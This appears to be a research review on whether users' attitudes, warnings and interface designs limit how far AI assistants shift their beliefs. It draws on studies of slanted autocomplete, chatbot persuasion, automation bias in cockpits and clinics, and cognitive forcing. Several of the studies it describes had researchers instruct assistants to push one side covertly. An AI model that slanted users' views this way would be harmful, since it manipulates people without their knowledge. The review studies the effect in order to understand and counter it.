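# Does a user's stance toward an AI assistant change how far it shifts their beliefs?

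## What stance means here, and how an experiment can show that it matters

People sometimes come away from using an AI assistant with different opinions. Researchers have measured such shifts after political conversations with chatbots and after short writing tasks with an autocomplete that favoured one side. Many users assume that their attitude limits the effect, because they check the output, edit it or don't trust it. A stance is the attitude or role a person brings to the assistant. Belief change is a difference in what the person thinks after using it, measured against their earlier answer or a control group.

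In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written an opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. As they wrote, an autocomplete that the researchers had set up to take one side suggested sentences. One participant, P2, felt no pressure from it because "I can always change it". While watching a replay of the session, P2 conceded having drifted from a neutral starting position, but was fine with that, since they could still remove anything disagreeable.

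It is unclear whether that thought protects P2. P2 will decide what to take out based on the opinion P2 holds at the end, which the autocomplete may already have shifted. But someone who expects to revise may read suggestions more critically than someone who treats them as finished text. An interview can't settle the question, because nobody can watch the same P2 write the same piece without the thought. Settling it takes an experiment with a comparison group, and the answer will depend on which stances the experimenters compare and what they measure.

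### Four kinds of stance

Role is what people understand their job to be. An author supplies the ideas, an editor starts from someone else's text, and a checker approves or rejects it. P2 was officially an author but reasoned like an editor. This shift seems to be common, because the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study often stopped planning their own sentences and started judging the ones on the screen.

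Awareness is whether the person knows that the assistant may be pushing a view. It differs from trust, which is how reliable the person thinks the assistant is. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) changed awareness without much changing trust. They told some participants that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and those participants changed their minds less in the conversation that followed. Their trust in generative AI in general fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale relative to the other participants' trust, which was too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

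Awareness doesn't guarantee different behaviour either. P5, another writer in Bhat and colleagues' study, noticed that the suggestions were all positive and decided not to use them. P5 still accepted a few to see how the tool worked, while thinking about how to delete them.

Motivation to be accurate is how much a person cares about getting the answer right, rather than just finishing the task. It matters a lot in this literature because many participants are online workers paid a fixed fee, which gives them a reason to accept whatever text they are shown and move on.

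### Four outcomes that studies often merge

An assistant can affect whether people follow its advice or accept its suggestions, what they write, the attitude they report afterwards, and the attitude they hold weeks later. Acting on the assistant's output is reliance, and it can happen without any lasting change of belief. Accepting suggested sentences, as people did in P5, is this kind of reliance.

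The size of the effect depends heavily on which of these a study records. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured three of them in one experiment with 1,506 people, again on social media and again with a one-sided autocomplete:

- Participants took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, and about one in four accepted nothing at all.
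- The opinions in their posts nevertheless differed from the control group's by half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.5).
- In a survey after the task, their own attitudes differed by about 0.2 standard deviations: 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

So the effect on the text was more than twice the effect on the attitude. Anyone who inferred the writers' beliefs from their posts would have overestimated how much those beliefs had changed. The participants answered the survey in the same sitting, so the experiment doesn't show what they thought a month later.

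It is easy to mix these up, even in careful work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with experts nominated by over 30 countries, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated output while discounting contradictory information. It lists the shift in the co-writers' opinions as an example. But a writer who drifts towards the assistant's view of social media hasn't necessarily discounted anything, because the screen may have shown no contradictory information. The difference matters in practice because checking an aid's output against the source can catch a wrong number, but it is much less clear what a writer should check an opinion against.

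### When a change of mind is unwanted

People often ask questions in order to change their beliefs. A belief change is unwanted when the influence behind it was covert, one-sided or false. Influence is covert if the person didn't know anyone was trying to change their mind. It is one-sided if the assistant gave only the evidence for one conclusion and let the person think that was a fair sample. A belief change counts as learning when the information is accurate and reasonably balanced, and the person would still endorse the new belief after finding out how they came to hold it.

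Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments. They add that researchers disagree about where the line falls in practice. P15, also from Bhat and colleagues' interviews, is an example that is hard to classify. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a run of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and fake news and harassment are real problems. But the researchers had told the assistant to raise only one side, and P15 didn't know that, so the influence was covert even if every sentence was true.

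Bengio and colleagues include an experiment in which talking to a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later. Here too, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push in one direction. Bengio and colleagues call the result "arguably beneficial", which seems right because the question has a factual answer and the chatbot pushed towards it. Whether social media is good for society has no such answer, so the judgement in that case has to rest on how covert and slanted the chatbot's influence was.

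A smaller belief change is therefore not necessarily better, because a person who resists everything an assistant says also resists its corrections.

### Moderation: the number that answers the question

Moderation is the case where one factor makes another factor's effect larger or smaller. Here the question is whether stance moderates the effect of the assistant, and a short equation captures it:

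attitude = a + b(assistant) + c(stance) + d(assistant × stance)

"Assistant" is 1 for people who used the assistant and 0 for people who worked without it. "Stance" is 1 for people with the stance of interest, say those who read a warning, and 0 for the rest. A higher attitude score means closer to the assistant's side. Filling in the ones and zeros gives the average attitude in four groups:

| | No assistant | Assistant | Effect of the assistant |
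|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | a | a + b | b |
| Warned | a + c | a + b + c + d | b + d |

The assistant moves unwarned people by b and warned people by b + d, so d is how much the warning changes the assistant's effect, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. (This d is a coefficient, not Cohen's d.) If the assistant moves unwarned people by 0.2 standard deviations and warned people by 0.1, then b is 0.2 and d is −0.1. The coefficient b describes unwarned people only. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that coding the groups as 0 and 1 makes each "main effect" the effect when the other factor is zero, not the average effect over everyone.

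Many experiments leave out the "no assistant" column. Everyone talks to the chatbot, and only the warning varies. The gap between the two groups is then c + d, which equals d only if the warning by itself doesn't change people's opinions. That seems a safe assumption for a general notice about language models that people read before discussing housing policy. It is much less safe for roles, because asking people to edit a text instead of writing one probably changes how they think about the topic even without AI. An experiment on roles therefore needs all four groups.

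### Assigned stances and measured ones

Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned participants to see a warning or not. The two groups therefore started out alike on average, in politics, temperament and everything else, so a gap between them at the end can be attributed to the warning. Uneven dropout could undermine this comparison, but the researchers found only limited evidence of it. They randomized the warning, not suspicion itself, and some people will have only skimmed it. The result is therefore the effect of showing people a warning, which is presumably smaller than the effect of getting them to take it seriously.

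The comparison group in that design also accounted for drift in people's answers. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting position, except for participants near the middle of the scale, whom it pushed in a random direction. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody argues with them. The raw change from before to after therefore mixes persuasion with this drift, and Orchinik and Rand say explicitly that it is not a clean estimate of persuasion. The drift affects both groups equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

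The alternative is to measure the stance people already have. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier findings that people who distrust AI shift their beliefs less when they talk to it. Distrust may not be the cause, because distrustful people may also hold firmer opinions, know more about the topic, or be stubborn. Any of these would produce the same pattern, a problem statisticians call confounding.

In Jakesch and colleagues' data, 30% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued against their own view, compared with 10% when it agreed with them. Comparing people who noticed the slant with people who didn't would therefore largely mean comparing opponents of the assistant's view with its supporters, and any difference in how far their views moved might have nothing to do with noticing.

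Even the measure of prior opinion was unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the experiment to ask people what they had thought at the start, and the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

It is also hard to tell whether making more effort protects people from influence. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. The slower participants may have been less influenced because they took more care. But accepting ready-made sentences also saves time, so the faster participants may have finished quickly partly because they were influenced.

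### How many people it takes

Suppose the assistant shifts attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, about what Jakesch and colleagues found, and a warning halves that shift. How large must an experiment be to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the reduction is real?

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* gives the rule that, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the usual significance threshold, plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. Warned and unwarned users differ by 0.1 standard deviations, so the experiment needs n = 2 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 1,570 people per group.

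The full two-by-two design needs more people because the estimate of d combines four averages, each with its own noise. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of the interaction as the sum of the four cell variances, each divided by the number of people in the cell. With n people in each cell, the standard error is √(4/n), so n = 4 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 3,140 per cell.

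| Comparison | True difference (standard deviations) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant or none, nobody warned | 0.2 | 390 | 780 |
| Warned or unwarned, everyone with the assistant | 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Full two-by-two interaction | 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,500 |

The sample in the bottom row is 16 times the sample in the top row, assuming the warning halves the assistant's effect. If the warning eliminated the effect entirely, each cell would need at least twice as many people as a group in the original experiment, according to a derivation for this kind of design by Data Colada, a blog on research methods. Each cell would need four times as many people if the warning reduced the effect by 70%, and eight times as many if it reduced it by 50%. Weak warnings are therefore harder to study, and most warnings are probably weak.

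Few experiments come close to these numbers. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports a survey of 159 studies from influential psychology journals, in which the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) points out one cause, which is that researchers often choose a sample size that suits the main effect and then report smaller effects from the same data.

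Jakesch and colleagues had about 500 people per group, which is plenty to detect a shift of 0.2. But if a warning halved that shift, an experiment comparing 500 people who were warned with 500 who weren't would miss the reduction about two times in three. If it estimated a reduction of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.07 to 0.17, so the data would be consistent with a warning that backfires slightly or one that removes most of the assistant's influence. It would be accurate to report that the experiment found no significant effect of the warning, but not to conclude that the warning doesn't work.

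When the result is significant, as it is one time in three, it overstates the warning's influence. Only unusually large estimates are significant at that sample size. By the same arithmetic, they average about 0.17, so a warning that halves the effect appears to nearly eliminate it.

A related mistake can happen with a sample of any size. Researchers sometimes find that the assistant significantly shifted beliefs in the unwarned group but not in the warned group, and conclude that the warning worked. But the two effects could be almost identical and fall on either side of the significance threshold. Only a test of d, the difference between the two effects, can show whether the warning worked. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons why so many interaction studies seem to succeed.

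Asking participants for their attitude beforehand is an alternative to recruiting thousands more people. Much of the noise in attitude scores comes from participants having disagreed with each other to begin with, and adjusting for their earlier answers removes it. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the number of participants needed per arm falls from 1,570 to about 565. Orchinik and Rand adjusted for earlier answers in both of their experiments. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately didn't ask first, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Both choices are defensible, but not asking first requires a larger sample.

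### Two theories that predict opposite results

Friestad and Wright (1994) started from advertising. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, they argue that people learn over time what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand take from this tradition the prediction that recognising an attempt creates resistance, so d should be negative for anyone who recognises it. The theory gives little support to P2's confidence, which came from being able to edit, because someone who doesn't recognise an attempt has no reason to resist it. Most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants thought the one-sided suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

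According to self-perception theory, people without firm opinions work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. Jakesch and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their result: a writer accepts a critical sentence into a post under their own name, then consults the post when answering a survey question. On this account, P2's thought could increase the shift in belief, because someone who was free to delete a sentence and kept it has better evidence of agreeing with it than someone who had no choice. So d should be zero or even positive for writers who feel in control.

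The best large test of whether writing changes opinions did not involve AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Some wrote an essay against their own view after being told the choice was theirs, some wrote one with the choice played down, and some wrote a neutral essay. Those who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay, but the sense of choice made no significant difference. If people were split evenly, each condition had about 1,600, enough by the earlier calculation to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, so this null result deserves more weight than most. It counts against the idea that feeling free to choose amplifies the effect, and does not support the idea that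 it protects people from being influenced.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to P2. Vaidis and colleagues were testing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. *Dissonance and self-perception*, a review of the two theories, applies dissonance to behaviour that conflicts with a person's attitude and self-perception to behaviour that fits it. Autocomplete users mostly seem to be in the second situation, accepting sentences that they broadly agree with or at least don't object to. Writers who know that the assistant is slanted but keep some of its sentences would help distinguish persuasion knowledge from self-perception. If recognising the slant protects them, their attitudes should hold steady, but if they infer their opinions from what they have written, their attitudes should move with the text they kept.

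## People asked to check an automated aid

Pilots supervised flight computers and doctors read scans alongside a computer's suggestions long before chatbots existed, so checking an automated aid is the oldest version of the protective stance that researchers have tested. Conditions also favour these checkers, because they know that the aid can fail and that catching its failures is their job, and they often have the correct information on the same screen. P2, who felt safe because the text could still be edited, had nothing comparable to check an opinion against. If checking fails even under the checkers' better conditions, being able to edit the text is not enough to justify P2's confidence.

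### Two kinds of error

Someone checking an automated aid can follow its wrong advice, such as by accepting a spelling checker's wrong correction. Researchers call this an error of commission. The person can also miss something because the aid missed it, such as a misspelt name with no red line under it, which is an error of omission.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and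 recommended a response.

Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, describes an aid that handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers told participants beforehand that the aid could make both kinds of error, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
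| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Based on the variance Skitka reports, the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, far larger than the 0.2 by which the slanted autocomplete shifted attitudes. Participants with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map contradicted each one. Only one person followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

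The aid still helped overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the other twelve. A study that reported only overall accuracy would have shown the improvement but not the drop on those twelve events.

Of the 40 people with the aid, 37 recalled the warning that it was not fully reliable. On average, participants guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Simple overconfidence in the aid can't explain their errors, because they followed it even though they underestimated its reliability.

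Everyone who had the aid heard the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped. Without it, people might have followed all six wrong instructions. The result does show that knowing an aid is fallible isn't enough to keep people from following it when it is wrong.

Differences between participants are harder to interpret. In Skitka's table of correlations, people who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44), although the accompanying text reports the opposite relationship. The table's version makes more sense, but it doesn't show that suspicion prevented errors. The researchers asked for these estimates after the flights, and people who caught the aid's mistakes would naturally follow fewer of them and remember more.

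Professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today reports that the researchers reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire and then triggered a false fire message. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers were right but didn't match what they had done, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews or surveys in which users of AI assistants describe how carefully they check.

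### Failing to look

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction when a gauge contradicts it may have seen the gauge and trusted the computer more, or may never have looked at the gauge. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving people both the computer's report and the gauge readings. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which stated how reliable each source was and the distance to the nearest airport.

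Scoring a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1 gave an average of 0.01. People mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but there was no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that errors of commission in the simulator came mainly from not checking.

I would be easy to overextend this, because choosing between two sentences on paper is much easier than glancing at a gauge while steering.

 

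If people miss an aid's errors because they don't check it closely, though, a general warning is poorly timed. They hear it once, before the task, and make the mistake twenty minutes later, when their attention is on something else.

### Training, partners and accountability

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick next tried to make people better at checking the aid. They tested 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group that it had to. A third group also had to verify, but first learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and was taught what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction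 from the aid.

| Instructions before the flight | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus training about the bias | 2.59 |

Training about the bias cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Skitka concludes that the order to verify had no impact, which is stronger than the data allow. The order reduced errors by 0.53. If the 96 crews and solo flyers were split evenly, with 32 in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer, so the order could have been useless or as good as the training. It is also uncertain whether the training beat the order, although Skitka reports that it did, because the gap of 0.72 errors is only about one and a half times its standard error.

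Neither a partner nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems while they monitored, much as a real co-pilot has other duties, and two people with divided attention may monitor no better than one. The comparison, between 48 pairs and 48 people flying alone, was also small, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

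Nothing reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a missing announcement, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person no occasion to check. To notice the omission, people have to keep watching the gauges as if they had no aid, so the aid saves them little effort.

This matters for opinions because the problem with one-sided help is mostly what it leaves out. A writer who carefully checks each suggestion will not find the opposing arguments that were omitted.

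Making people accountable sometimes reduces automation bias, depending partly on what they are accountable for. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, summarises flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but the researchers hadn't assigned that feeling, so it may not have caused the checking. Conscientious pilots probably both feel accountable and check their instruments.

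A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students made more identification errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, unless the experimenters held them accountable. Each condition had only about 13 people, so this result is a weak basis for a policy. The more plausible reading of all this work is that accountability helps when it gives people a reason to look at the evidence, and that professionals may already have as much reason to do so as an experimenter can give them.

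### Experts and busy people

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), they argue that complacency and bias both come from how people allocate limited attention, so people skip verification most when they are under load.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was laborious to verify. People without other work to distract them can therefore still fail to check an aid because checking is hard. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies had tested the bias against a control condition, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

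Experience can make people rely on an automated aid less or more. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of decision aids, mostly in medicine. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports their findings that people rely less on an aid as they become more confident in their own decisions, but that familiarity with the technology can also make them doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

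The clearest numbers on expertise come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

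Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The fall in accuracy overstates the harm the AI did, because the starting figures come from cases where its suggestion was right, so part of the fall reflects the loss of good advice. The AI's 30% error rate is also high for a commercial product, although rarer errors might be even easier to miss.

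### Measuring reliance without rewarding distrust

A warning that makes people ignore an aid altogether would eliminate errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. To tell whether a warning has improved people's judgement, researchers need to record both whether they follow correct advice and whether they reject wrong advice, since calibrated reliance requires both.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is wrong on 20. A user follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 76 of the 80 right ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the user follows, 12/20 or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the user rejects, 4/80 or 5%. Because there are only two possible answers, the user is also right on the 8 questions where they reject wrong advice, so they get 76 + 8 = 84 questions right.

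Now suppose that a warning halves over-reliance. That could happen in very different ways:

| User | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 12 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 60% | 5% | 84 |
| Now checks better | 6 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 30% | 5% | 90 |
| Now distrusts everything more | 6 of 20 | 52 of 80 | 30% | 35% | 66 |

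The distrustful user is no better at telling good advice from bad. Both before and after the warning, the user follows right advice 35 percentage points more often than wrong advice. The warning only makes the user less willing to follow advice, right or wrong, which results in 18 more wrong answers. A study that reported only over-reliance would give both warnings the same score.

The rate at which people adopt an AI's errors also depends on which cases are counted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help and harmfully adopted an AI error in 12 of them. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong. The 0.2% measures how much harm the AI did in the trial, while the 10% is closer to a measure of how well the pathologists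 checked it.

Even over-reliance as defined above can include mistakes that people would have made without the AI. If a user would have answered "yes" anyway and the AI wrongly says "yes", the user appears to follow the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that take into account the answer a person gave before seeing the advice. One is the share of people's own wrong answers that they correct when the AI is right. The other is the share of their own right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Ideally, both are close to 100%.

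### Checking a language model

Older aids mostly gave an alarm, a category or a number, whereas a language model also gives reasons in fluent prose. Okumura argues that this makes its advice more credible, and that people who use one assistant for many subjects often cannot verify what it says about a given subject. Automation bias is plausibly worse with language models, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

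In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied Schemmer and colleagues' measures to 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians didn't defer blindly to the model. They corrected 64% of their own wrong answers when it was right, and when it was wrong they kept 65% of their own right answers and gave up the other 35%.

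Their judgement of the sources made a large difference in both directions:

- When the model was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't.
- When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 35% of the time if they thought a source supported the model, and 92% of the time if they didn't.

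These physicians were checking sources, as careful users are supposed to, and had been told to judge them separately from whether the answer was correct. In 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they abandoned a correct one. The numbers are small, and the physicians' judgements weren't randomly assigned, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, a source can support a false claim, so an assistant that chooses the sources can give a wrong answer whose sources hold up when checked.

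*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a state-of-the-art language model biased physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when its advice was wrong.

Other trials with physicians show that ignoring good advice is also a real problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but they sometimes failed to adopt correct suggestions. They were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early, which is one reason some designers make people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

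Several of these studies used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes. People using the newer models see fewer wrong answers, but they don't necessarily accept a smaller share of them. Someone who has seen a hundred good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one.

### Following an answer and believing it

All of these tasks have a right answer, which lets researchers count errors but limits what the results can show about belief. A student who presses a button because the aid recommended it may have formed no view about the gauge. The pilots who shut down an engine changed their behaviour but, as far as the questionnaire could detect, not their opinion about the correct procedure. They still believed afterwards that a fire message alone was not enough reason to shut down an engine.

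Chanda and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring a change of mind, because physicians answered, saw the model's answer, and then answered again. But a physician who revised an answer may have become convinced, or may have deferred to the model as more likely to be right on an unfamiliar question. The revised answer would look the same in either case. Asking the physician the same question a week later, without the model, would help to distinguish the two.

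## Making people commit before the AI speaks

In Skitka's flight simulation, almost all participants followed at least one of the aid's wrong instructions, even though almost all remembered the warning that it could fail. One possible remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to design the interface so that people have to think when the advice arrives. A simple version hides the AI's answer until the user has given their own. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first plausible diagnosis.

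Cognitive forcing puts people in a stance without asking them to adopt it. People who have to answer before the AI does start by writing their own answer, whatever they think of the AI, and only edit afterwards.

### Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

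Three designs were meant to force people to think:

- In the first, people made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

All three came with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Two comparison designs showed the same suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Some participants also worked without any AI. The researchers analysed answers from 199 people. The results below are for the first choice, finding the main source of carbohydrate, and combine the three forcing designs because participants mostly did equally well with each.

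| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no AI to follow | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (Cohen's d = 0.36). But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost because of the AI's wrong suggestions.

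A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies that people also followed the AI less often when it was right, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as somewhat less willing to follow the AI overall. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to 19.

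The experiment measured reliance. Nobody tested afterwards whether participants had come away with mistaken beliefs about food.

### The people who benefited liked it less

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed explanations immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off largely on correlations showing that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Catching the AI's mistakes could explain some of this pattern, since it gives people a good reason to trust the AI less.

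The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoyed it more and from 50% to 37% in the other half. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped people who already liked to think.

That conclusion is shaky, because the two drops differ by only 7 points, and that difference has a standard error of about 11 if the four averages are treated as independent. When the AI was wrong, correct identification of the carbohydrate source rose by 21 points in one half and 17 in the other. Accuracy on the complete decision, including the best replacement, fits the conclusion better. It rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest. People who enjoyed thinking plausibly benefited more, but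 this experiment is too small to establish it.

People who enjoyed thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the other half rated the two kinds about the same. If an assistant let users turn forcing off, some of the people who benefited most from it might be the first to do so.

### Forcing with language models

Language models often produce a plan or a whole draft, which is harder to check than a single suggested ingredient. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI first set out the steps it would take. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

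The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so their ratings were again a poor guide to what worked. The study again measured reliance, and participants thought critically about a plan the AI had already made instead of committing to their own.

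Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested commitment and found that it gave no protection. Thirty-four employees of a large company each answered eight questions about its staff policies. They had the relevant document and a language model's suggested answer, which was wrong for four of the questions. One group had to write an answer before seeing the model's, another had to read the document first, and a third saw highlighted passages. These conditions applied to half of each person's questions.

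Wrong suggestions lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.8 to 4.3 on a rubric of six yes-or-no questions, and none of the features significantly reduced that damage. But each group had only about 11 people, and participants were already rejecting most of the bad advice, using 13% of the wrong suggestions and 92% of the right ones. Buçinca and colleagues' participants followed 64% of wrong suggestions when they saw them immediately, so forcing could prevent many more errors in that study. The null result is therefore weak evidence that writing first doesn't help.

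Some people kept a correct answer in their text and added the AI's wrong one. In one reply, a participant told an employee that they could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, then explained how to book with a personal card. People can keep both answers in a written reply, even if the two contradict each other, while a multiple-choice task makes them choose one.

Another participant first wrote that they didn't have the information. After seeing the AI's suggestion, they replaced this with a reworded version of the AI's false claim. They didn't use the copy button, so a log of copied text would not have recorded the change. One person disliked having to write first because "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch", which is also why a ready-made draft is tempting. The researchers measured the final text and whether people had used the suggestion,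 so it is unclear what participants believed about company policy afterwards.

### When bias reaches the first answer

Deciding first could also protect people's beliefs, because they form a judgement before they see the AI's answer. This works only if the AI's earlier answers haven't already influenced that judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested what happens over hundreds of decisions.

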